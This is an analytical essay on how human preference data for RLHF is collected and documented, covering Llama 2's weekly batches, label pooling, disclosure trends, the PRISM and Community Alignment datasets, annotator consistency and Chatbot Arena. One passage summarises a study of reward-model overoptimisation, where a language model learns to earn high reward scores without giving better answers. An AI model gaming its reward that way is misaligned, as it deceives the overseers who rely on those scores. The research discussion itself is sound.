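Anthropic published the HH-RLHF comparisons but few records of how the collection changed over time. When Meta released the Llama 2 family of language models in July 2023, it kept its 1,418,091 comparisons private, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for each of the fourteen weekly batches.

### What changed from week to week

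Annotators wrote a prompt and then had to choose one of two answers, which came from two variants of the model with varying temperature settings. They rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, under different instructions.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
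|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
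| 13 | 210,881 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

The last batch was 45 times the size of the first, and the last three contain 45% of all the comparisons. Meta attributes the growth to new annotators joining and to existing ones getting faster with practice. It doesn't report how many people worked in any week, so an outsider can't tell how much each factor contributed.

An example in the table is one answer together with the conversation before it. The average example nearly doubled in length, which Meta attributes to deliberately collecting more conversations with several turns. This fits the second half of the project, when dialogues went from 3.6 turns to 4.3, but not the first half, when examples grew longer while dialogues lost turns. Longer answers are the more likely cause in the first half. If annotators favoured long answers, training on their labels would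 have made the next model's answers longer still, but the averages can't confirm this.

Meta also deliberately made the prompts harder, asking annotators for fairly simple ones at first and then for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. As a check, it used a reward model to score answers to each batch's prompts, and the scores fell over time. Prompt length would not have shown the increase in difficulty, since it averaged about 30 tokens in the third-to-last week and about 32 in the last.

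The models changed too, though not necessarily every week. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions and collected new comparisons using the latest version before each round of tuning. Meta doesn't list which versions generated the responses in each batch.

Less is known about the annotators. Meta describes four entrance tests, one of which required candidates to agree with its own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Anthropic had chosen not to select people by agreement. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their feedback data, links Meta's tests to the writing of example answers for training and leaves open whether people who compared answers also took them. Meta says the tests selected annotators for "our different data collection tasks", which suggests that they did. If so, the tests would have limited the drift caused by new recruits,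 but the labels would partly reflect the views of Meta's staff.

In the safety data, annotators marked whether each answer was safe. An auditor should question Meta's decision to leave out every comparison in which they had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta did so because it believed that people would prefer safer answers. Some of those labels were surely slips, but others may have been deliberate judgements that contradicted Meta's belief, for instance where the safe answer was a useless refusal. Meta doesn't say how many comparisons it removed. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the remaining safety comparisons, so a "chosen" answer is often a bad one, as in HH-RLHF.

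Meta also mixed in data collected by others. It trained its safety reward model on all of HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons, including any faults in them. Meta reports 122,387 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, which matches neither Anthropic's paper nor the released files.

### Why a label from week 2 differs from one from week 14

Over the fourteen weeks, the share of comparisons that annotators rated "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. According to Touvron and colleagues, this happened because the models improved, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

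That is probably the main reason, but other changes would have shifted the ratings in the same direction. Responses to harder prompts are more difficult to judge, and new annotators may be less sure of themselves. Meta also collected answers from each new model version and its predecessor in the same round to check that the new one was no worse, and successive versions are likely to resemble each other. Meta could test these explanations with its private data, for example by looking only at annotators who worked on the whole project.

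A comparison from week 2 might pair a correct answer to a simple question with a garbled one, while a comparison from week 14 might pair two correct answers to a difficult question, one slightly clearer than the other. Reducing the ratings to a choice of A or B makes the two labels look the same, even though the annotator noticed an obvious failure in the first case and made a judgment of taste in the second. The rejected answer from week 14 may well be better than the chosen answer from week 2.

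An auditor reading reward model scores should account for how many of the comparisons are near-ties. Meta's helpfulness model predicted the annotator's choice in 80.7% of test comparisons rated "significantly better", but in only 54.3% of those rated "negligibly better/unsure", where guessing would get 50%. As near-ties become more common, average accuracy falls even if neither the model nor the annotators get worse. Meta also held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing, so the first batch counts as much in the test as the last, which had 45 times as many comparisons.

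Meta used the ratings in training too, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker ratings. If the chosen answer already scores two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin pushes the scores much further apart. This treats "significantly better" as the same difference in quality every week, but that difference would change if annotators adjusted their standards to the answers they had seen lately, as people tend to do. The margin raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to about 63%, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3.

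Adding a round number $t$ to the formula for a comparison makes the problem precise. The two answers now come from different variants, $\pi_t^a$ and $\pi_t^b$:

$$P_t(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \underbrace{\mu_t(x)\;\pi_t^a(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_t^b(y_2 \mid x)}_{q_t(x,\,y_1,\,y_2)}\;p^*_t(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that round $t$ produces a particular prompt and pair of answers. If a developer collects $n_t$ comparisons in each round and puts them all in one file, the label distribution in the file is

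$$\bar{p}(c \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{\sum_t n_t\, q_t(x, y_1, y_2)\; p^*_t(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\sum_t n_t\, q_t(x, y_1, y_2)}$$

Pooling the labels gives a weighted average of how people judged in each round. A round gets more weight if the developer bought more labels in it, or if that round's models were more likely to write the answers being compared. Neither factor depends on whose judgement was better. In Llama 2, the first batch makes up 0.4% of the comparisons and the fourteenth makes up 17.6%.

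Meta's practice of sampling from both the new and the previous model version would help an auditor here. The Bradley-Terry model can place answers from different rounds on one scale only if some comparisons connect them, and comparisons between the two versions do. The same annotators also judged both versions in the same period, so the result doesn't depend on how people judged earlier. But an auditor could find these comparisons only if each row included the name of the model that produced each answer.

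### Two rounds that cancel out

Pooling labels in one file can hide a change in the annotators' instructions. In an invented example, a developer has annotators choose between a longer and a shorter answer to each prompt. The developer first instructs them to reward thoroughness, then decides that its model's answers are too wordy and revises the instructions to penalise padding. The prompts, models and annotators stay the same.

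| Instructions | Comparisons | Longer answer wins | Share | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Revised version | 3,000 | 1,050 | 35% | −0.62 |
| Both, pooled | 4,000 | 1,750 | 43.75% | −0.25 |

The last column converts each share $p$ into a Bradley-Terry score gap between the longer and the shorter answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The longer answer scores 0.85 points higher under the first instructions and 0.62 points lower under the revised ones. A reward model that trains on the pooled file and responds only to length will score the longer answer 0.25 points lower, a mild preference for shorter answers that annotators showed in neither round.

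Even the sign of that result depends on the budget. If the developer had bought 1,000 comparisons in each round, the longer answer would have won 52.5% of the time, and the reward model would have learned to score longer answers slightly higher, with a gap of 0.10.

Pooling the rounds also obscures how well length predicts the annotators' choices. Predicting that the longer answer wins in the first round and the shorter one in the second is right 66.25% of the time. The best single rule for the pooled file, always predicting the shorter answer, is right only 56.25% of the time, which could mislead readers into thinking that the annotators were careless or that length hardly matters to people.

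A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so it may do better than this if the two rounds differ in other ways. For example, it might learn to favour length in answers written in the earlier model's style, which no one would have intended.

The missing field is the version of the instructions in force when the annotator made each label. With it, anyone could split the 4,000 rows by version and see 70% in one group and 35% in the other. A date would show that something changed but not what, and a batch number could miss the change if the developer revised the instructions mid-week. Developers often introduce a new model at about the same time as new instructions. The auditor then also needs the model version to tell whether annotators came to dislike long answers or the new model padded its answers more.

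OpenAI made this kind of change with InstructGPT. Chalkidis points out that it told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. The instructions also changed during the project, and the InstructGPT paper links to the final version. An annotator choosing between a helpful falsehood and an unhelpful truth could therefore have preferred either one, depending on the task.

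### Whether to keep using old batches

Although old labels can mislead, Meta still used them selectively in training Llama 3, the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. Meta collected new comparisons in each round and deployed several new models for annotation after each. These models could differ in their training data and strengths, and one specialized in code. In every round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had so far. For Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the language model directly, it mainly used the latest batches because their answers were closer to what the current model would write.

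For comparisons involving images, Meta sampled answers from a pool of its best recent models and updated the pool every week, so knowing the week of a comparison is not enough to identify its models. For this data, Meta used only recent batches for Direct Preference Optimization and dropped those that no longer resembled the current model's output, such as those from before a change of base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't make clear whether Meta deleted the dropped batches or just stopped training on them, a distinction that matters to archivists.

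Meta also trained Llama 3 only on the two strongest ratings and discarded comparisons between similar answers. If near-ties became more common as the models improved, as they did with Llama 2, this rule removed a growing share of each round's comparisons. Meta had also renamed the weakest rating from "negligibly better/unsure" to "marginally better", so annotators could no longer record that they were unsure.

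Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choice between old and new labels experimentally. They were studying overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to earn high scores from the reward model without giving better answers. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters. Each round produced comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the team combined the rounds in one of three ways:

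- training the reward model on the latest round only
- training it on all rounds together
- training it on a sample from all rounds, with the total held at the size of one round.

Using all the data worked best, most clearly when the language model had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. All three methods avoided the collapse that occurred with a single round of RLHF when training went further. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round.

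By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the labels had four times as much data as the others, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to that. Its result therefore doesn't show that old labels are as good as new ones. The sample is a fairer test of age because it replaces some new labels with old ones and keeps the total the same. The reward model trained on the sample did slightly better than the one trained on the latest round alone, so comparisons of older models' answers seem to do little harm and may help a bit.

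But the labels in this experiment came from a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters, not from people, and the same model was used in every round. In the notation above, $\pi_t$ changed from round to round while $p^*$ stayed fixed. The experiment therefore supports keeping labels when only the models have changed. It did not test labels that people made under superseded instructions, and in the invented example, using all the labels produces the misleading gap of −0.25. A useful follow-up would switch to a simulated judge with different preferences halfway through and test whether using all the data still gives the best results.

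Llama 2 gives another reason to keep old material. Up to its third RLHF version, Meta fine-tuned each model only on the best answers from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. Meta then brought back top answers from all previous versions and reports that this solved the problem, though it gives no figures. These were answers rather than labels, but Meta could reverse its decision only because it had kept them. Similarly, a developer that stores old comparisons with their instructions can decide later which ones still apply, instead of having to trust all of them or none.

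### What developers disclose

Chalkidis used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families, covering releases up to August 2025. The questions include how developers hired and prepared annotators, where prompts came from, how much data there was, what developers filtered out and whether they published the data. The table summarises what Chalkidis found about human feedback.

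| Family | Fullest account | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | InstructGPT: about 40 annotators with demographics, final instructions, number of prompts | GPT-4 describes the process briefly; nothing on annotators since |
| Claude (Anthropic) | HH-RLHF: annotators, excerpts from instructions, published comparisons | Claude 3 and 4 mention workers on several data platforms |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2: procedure, ratings, batch sizes | Llama 3 describes the procedure; Llama 4 mentions a mix of vendors' and synthetic data |
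| Gemini (Google) | Raters compared answers | Brief remarks on prompts and comparisons |
| Gemma (Google) | Raters compared answers | Little added |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Annotators ranked answers; six labelling criteria | Qwen 3 gives broad aims |

Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had detailed accounts of their human preference data, all from 2022 or 2023, and only Anthropic released its comparisons. Chalkidis could not establish whether the latest GPT and Claude models in the survey used such data. The grades are one person's judgement, but the decline in documentation is steep enough that small changes to them would not remove it.

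Meta's documentation of its preference data lost detail between Llama 2 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, Meta published a row of figures for every batch. For Llama 3, it published the share of comparisons in each subject (82% were general English), but no total or breakdown by round. It describes the Llama 3 annotation process as "similar to Llama 2", so readers have to guess which parts still apply.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, found the same pattern in the documentation of pretraining data. They checked 41 model releases, up to August 2026, against 24 criteria. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, disclosure fell eleven times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Llama's score went from 10 to 6 and then to 8. The study excluded preference data, so it can't show what the newest reports contain about human feedback.

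Total scores can hide losses, as when the open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17 even though OLMo 3 failed three criteria that OLMo 2 had met and met three that it had not. Islam and Zaman also credited a release for older documentation only if its developer explicitly said the information still applied. Auditors of preference data should use the same rule, because a procedure that was accurate for one model may have changed several times before the next.

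Transparency also declined more widely in 2025. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, one of which concerns the instructions given to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and Meta's score fell by 29 points. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

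### The case for secrecy

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping comparisons private. Labelling is expensive, and a competitor who got the results for free could train on them immediately. Annotation instructions are also sensitive because they describe what a company wants its next product to do, and safety instructions may describe the attacks the company fears most.

Chalkidis thinks secrecy explains only some of the silence. Developers now write more about reasoning and new abilities. They may also feel that their feedback methods are no longer novel enough to describe, or they may rely more on labels from AI models. These reasons could plausibly explain shorter reports, but they don't justify leaving out basic facts. If nothing has changed since the last model, a developer can say so in one sentence. If AI models have replaced annotators, an auditor needs to know that first.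 Chalkidis also objects that silence hides the work and working conditions of annotators, many of them in poorer countries.

The commercial argument is also much weaker for records about the comparisons than for the comparisons themselves. Meta published the size of every batch, the trend in the ratings and its policy of making prompts harder without releasing any of the comparisons. A rival can't train a model on the fact that the ninth batch had 127,235 comparisons, or on the number of annotators, the dates on which instructions changed or the share of labels that a filter removed. Such records do reveal something about a company's budget and schedule, but much of that information loses its value once the model is on sale.

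Annotation instructions are the hardest case because they are commercially sensitive but essential to interpreting the labels. A developer could show them to an auditor in confidence, or publish them once a newer version has replaced them. Either option would let someone outside the company check the labels against the rules annotators followed.

Companies have little reason to volunteer any of this. Wan and colleagues found that five of the most important developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle of the index, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain nothing from a high one. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose extensively and still run a business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask more questions before buying than people do before using a free chatbot.

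## PRISM and Community Alignment: datasets that keep annotators' context

Commercial developers gain little by disclosing who judged their data, but researchers who study how people disagree need that information, and some publish it. PRISM, from a team led by University of Oxford researchers, and Community Alignment, from Meta, both let outsiders see many judgements by the same annotator.

### How PRISM links people to their scores

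For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

PRISM's participants first filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and use of language models. They described their values in their own words, wrote the instructions they would give an AI system, and rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy were to them.

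The team then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that people around them disagreed on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers at each later turn. At the end, participants rated the reasons for their choice and wrote a comment.

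PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 comparisons and 68,371 scored answers. Each participant's pseudonymous number appears in both the survey file and the conversation files. Each answer has a score, the name and provider of its model, and its position in the conversation. A reader who finds a surprisingly low score can look up the other answers shown alongside it, the participant's comment, and their survey responses.

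The consent form explained that the team would publish pseudonymised data for future research, and it gave participants 14 days to withdraw it. The form didn't mention AI training, which the dataset's terms allow, or commercial reuse, which the licence on the participants' own writing allows. An auditor who read only the licence would think participants had agreed to more than they had.

### How Community Alignment collects choices and reasons

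*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), by researchers at Meta, examines the lack of variety in the answers that annotators see. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose between hand-picked answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers expressed such similar values that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

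That analysis leaves out every case where a respondent chose a fourth option, a standard answer from Meta's Llama model. Americans chose it 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that this answer usually expressed the same values as one of the other options, and they also publish the results with it included. The exclusion is well-documented appraisal, but someone who saw only the 41% would not know about it.

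Their remedy is to have one model write several answers at once, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". This raised the share of four-answer sets containing at least one answer that expressed traditional values from an average of 15% with ordinary sampling to 60%. Models trained on the more varied answers also learned the intended values much better, although an AI judge supplied the labels in that experiment. The record of a preference dataset therefore needs to include how its answers were generated.

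Community Alignment uses this method with human annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling platform hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose one of four answers at each turn, for two to four turns. In the first turn, one model wrote three deliberately varied answers, and the fourth was a default Llama answer.

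The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, so 2,582 prompts have judgements from at least ten people. Annotators wrote the other prompts. They also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons; one praised an answer for "its measured advice". The release links choices and reasons to individual annotators and includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The paper's main text describes pay and quality checks but not the consent terms.

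### Answers to the audit questions

| Audit question | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who judged, on what terms | Survey profile for each person, pay, full consent text | Choices linked to individuals, countries, pay range |
| 2. Instructions in force | Published task wording, with no guidance on what makes a good answer | Choose the preferred answer, after a training phase |
| 3. Models and settings | Model name for each answer, settings for all 21 models | Method for producing varied answers, plus a default answer |
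| 4. Discarded, relabelled, merged | No filtering of conversations before release | Attention tests and audits, but no count of removals in the main text |
| 5. Same file, and trained on | Permanent identifier, but entries can be removed on request | Public copy, with no link to a particular released model |

PRISM answers the first three questions better than HH-RLHF or Llama 2 does. But its records were easier to keep, because the team collected everything in a month with one set of instructions and a fixed list of models. PRISM therefore doesn't show that a developer could keep equally good records over years of changing collection rounds. Its records also have gaps, because Kirk and colleagues couldn't see any instructions that companies may have added to the commercial models.

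Kirk and colleagues handled relabelling well. Participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways, and the team first had GPT-4 Turbo sort the descriptions into groups. The model made mistakes, such as classifying "american" as white, so two researchers checked and corrected the groups. The release keeps the participants' own words, so anyone who disagrees with a grouping can redo it.

Detailed records also make a dataset's errors easier to find. According to the paper's text, an automated check flagged 0.06% of PRISM's content as potentially harmful. But the paper's table lists 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, which is 0.6%. Anyone can confirm the count using the released flags.

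Other facts get lost when researchers cite the dataset. Only 1,396 of PRISM's 1,500 participants held conversations, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison table lists 1,500 annotators. The same table lists 115 annotators for HH-RLHF. Anthropic's red-teaming project had the same number of workers complete its demographic survey, so the figure is probably the number of survey respondents.

On the fifth question, PRISM's maintainers make conflicting promises. They say they won't update the dataset after release, but also that they will remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying a request. Removing entries is right, but it would leave different versions of the data in circulation under one identifier. A dated list of removals and a new hash after each one would let readers tell the versions apart.

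### What linked records can show

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's profiles to test how much the choice of annotators affects how models rank. They ranked the 21 models by participants' scores, then repeated the ranking for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa.

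The regional results need caution. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people are noisy, and PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa and 60 from Asia. An auditor can see from the profiles that 91 of the 118 African participants were born in South Africa, which the ranking alone would not show.

A second experiment simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, the model they chose did at least as well across the whole US sample as one chosen by a representative group, but it did worse for non-white participants. Without participants' profiles, researchers could have seen only the average result.

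Neither dataset fully separates disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Community Alignment's shared prompts show how a group split, but not whether each person would make the same choice again.

### When annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference only when asked. To find such labels, the paper proposes four diagnostics:

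- whether a person rates the same item similarly at different times
- whether rewording an item changes the rating
- whether changing the order of the answers changes the choice
- whether a person takes a consistent position across different items about the same value.

The team applied the first test to PRISM and the second to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

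The PRISM paper compares the ratings one person gave to answers to very similar prompts, and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. It reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or about 20%. That figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because in 70 of the 136 pairs the prompts were identical but the answers were not, and different answers can deserve different scores.

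When the prompt, answer and model all had to match, 44 cases remained. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as ratings that reflected no real preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on the rapper Kanye West was balanced or evasive.

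PRISM's design may also explain some of these cases. After the opening turn, participants saw two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. A participant may have moved one slider just to pick a winner. PRISM records the conversation and turn of each score, so a reader can check how many of the 44 cases arose this way.

PluriHarms compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, the evidence covers few prompts, and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent.

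### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known result uses a different measure. For each annotator $a$ and type of harm $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings, of the same size}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator's ratings varied less across prompts about that harm than across prompts in general. The team treats this as a sign of stable views.

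They then simulated a small labelling project. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated its harm above 50. Drawing only from the half of annotators with the lowest ratios, instead of from everyone, flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half's harm ratings were also 13.2 points higher on average.

The abstract describes those 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the appendix shows they are the gap between the two halves. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The simulation also lacked a control that used a random half of the annotators, so it is unclear how many labels would flip just from using fewer people.

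Filtering by this ratio could remove annotators who sensibly distinguish between mild and serious cases. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a request to stalk someone 95 will have a high variance for privacy, while one who rates both 90 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The experiment shows that choosing whose ratings to keep can change what counts as harmful. A developer who filters this way should record the rule and keep the rejected ratings. Otherwise nobody can later test whether the rule removed careless annotators or lenient ones.

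Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency, so demographic information can't replace repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items and estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are needed to judge one person's consistency. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, so even an 8% rate would give only about five repeats.

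Repeats also don't reveal when annotators consistently apply different meanings. For example, one person may always read "helpful" as informative, and another as emotionally supportive. Written reasons such as those in Community Alignment can reveal this difference, though Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

### Why the form of the question belongs in the record

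The same person can also give conflicting labels when the form of the question changes. *Peering Through Preferences*, a 2023 study by Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover, collected both ratings of single answers and rankings of pairs. The two implied conflicting preferences about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. People tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers. The form of the question also affected evaluation, with models trained on rankings doing better when the judges ranked answers but not when they rated them.

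This weakens one of Kirk and colleagues' reasons for using ratings in PRISM, which is that ratings can be converted to rankings but not the reverse. The converted ranking may not match the one the participant would have given. Kirk and colleagues now think it might have been better to collect rankings, or both.

PRISM provides newer evidence of a related effect. The qualities participants said mattered to them in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing a model in conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the model or the design of the task may explain the difference. A record should therefore state whether a label comes from a general question or from one about a particular response.

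Community Alignment's annotators choose one answer from four, which shows the answer they preferred but not how they would have ranked the other three. Zhang and colleagues count this as one comparison, just as they count a choice between two answers in HH-RLHF, so the totals for the two datasets don't measure the same amount of information. To interpret any of these labels, an auditor needs to know the exact wording, the scale, the number of answers shown and whether ties were possible.

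### What annotators' judgements are for

Even a stable answer to a clear question can be used in different ways. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the public.

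These roles call for different procedures. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, removing those who often disagree with the designers makes sense. If they represent the public, it defeats the purpose. Coyne applies the distinction to the design of labelling projects, but it also determines what an archival description should contain:

| Role | What the description should state |
|---|---|
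| Extension of the designer | Every version of the instructions, the designers' own example labels, the agreement required and any judgements overruled |
| Evidence about facts | Annotators' relevant expertise, the sources they could consult and how far they agreed |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community, how the developer sampled it and the full spread of answers |
| Authority | How the developer chose representatives, which decisions it agreed to follow and every departure from them |

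OpenAI described InstructGPT as "aligning to our preferences", and generally rejected candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne considers this a fairly clear case of extension. Meta's entrance tests for Llama 2 also required agreement with its own team, so they fit the same role.

Coyne classifies HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic said it mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which mixed in Anthropic's own judgements. Coyne warns that a developer can misdescribe its annotators' role and so appear to share responsibility it has kept for itself. An auditor can detect this only if the dataset's description includes both the annotators' stated role and records of how the developer treated disagreement.

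PRISM's ratings are best described as evidence about people's views. Kirk and colleagues want wider participation in AI development, but they acknowledge that they can't give participants the power to change deployed models. Only the UK and US samples were designed to match the census, and even those needed some correction. Community Alignment records which answers people prefer and keeps their disagreements, so its data can also be described as evidence about a community's views.

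Coyne's scheme is based on how projects describe themselves, and Coyne acknowledges that experiments are needed to test whether different instructions change how annotators approach the task. One person may also combine several roles in a single judgement. Still, stating the intended role takes a developer almost no effort, and it matters when others reuse the data. Someone could download PRISM's ratings and reduce them to a majority vote, making evidence of disagreement look like a single public preference.

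### Privacy and the archival remedies

Linking annotators' profiles to their conversations helps auditors, but it also puts the annotators' privacy at risk. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, immigration, workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and 23 countries of birth have only one participant each. An acquaintance who knew that someone from one of those countries had taken part might recognise them from the profile and then read everything they wrote.

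Kirk and colleagues took reasonable precautions. They asked participants not to give identifying details, searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses, and manually checked all 167 flagged passages that participants had written, finding no personal information. Their terms also forbid attempts to identify anyone. But the automated search can't detect a revealing combination of age, religion and life story, and someone could still ignore the terms. Withdrawing also gives participants limited protection, because deleting a public entry doesn't delete other people's copies.

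Archives often hold records that are too sensitive to publish but too valuable to destroy. One remedy is a closure period, during which nobody outside the archive can read them. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, and the United Kingdom generally does so for 100. This protects most people for their lifetimes, but auditors of a language model can't wait that long. Closure suits material that auditors rarely need, such as the key linking annotators' numbers to their payment accounts. It can also be an alternative to destroying data early. According to PRISM's consent form, the team will store the raw data for three years after publication, which may be too short for someone investigating an older model.

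Restricted access is the better remedy for most linked preference data. An archive can let approved researchers work with sensitive records under a signed agreement, often on a secure system that prevents copying. This allows an audit while the model is still in use. It also adds cost and gives someone the power to refuse access. The developer under examination shouldn't have that power, so an independent archive or university could hold the data and apply published rules.

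A developer can still publish part of the record. The consistency tests need only a stable annotator number, the items and the ratings, and the team found that demographic traits added almost nothing to them. Publishing the number without a profile therefore gives outsiders much of the benefit at a lower risk. Some risk remains when annotators write their own prompts, because the number links everything one person wrote. In that case, the developer could publish the scores and model names under the annotator number and restrict access to the conversations and survey profiles.

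## Votes from users: Chatbot Arena and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

PRISM could record so much about its annotators because it recruited them. Developers also learn from feedback left by people who came to use a chatbot. Two sources of this feedback are Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

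Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. *$100M in eight months* (Angelopoulos) reports more than 82 million votes by mid-2026 and more than 10 million visitors a month.

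The site doesn't show every pair of models equally often. Close contests need more votes to settle, so the operators concentrated on those. Chiang and colleagues then designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. The probability of showing pair $a$ is

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a + 1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\sigma_a^2$ measures how much they vary. A pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to appear as an equally variable pair with 1,000. To stop frequently shown pairs from dominating the ranking, each vote counts in inverse proportion to this probability. An auditor who wants to repeat that calculation needs the probability in force at the moment of each vote, which nobody can recover from the conversation.

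The operators also discard conversations that reveal a model's identity. At first they searched for the names of models and companies, which would also catch an innocent question about OpenAI's history. In July 2025 they added a language model to the filter to look for prompts intended to reveal which model is answering.

### No instructions, known annotators or rounds

Arena's voters get no guidance on what makes an answer better. Chiang and colleagues chose simple comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one grading rubric. One voter may reward accuracy and another humor without either breaking a rule. An auditor therefore needs a history of the interface rather than a set of instructions, since a new button or layout can change the labels much as revised instructions would.

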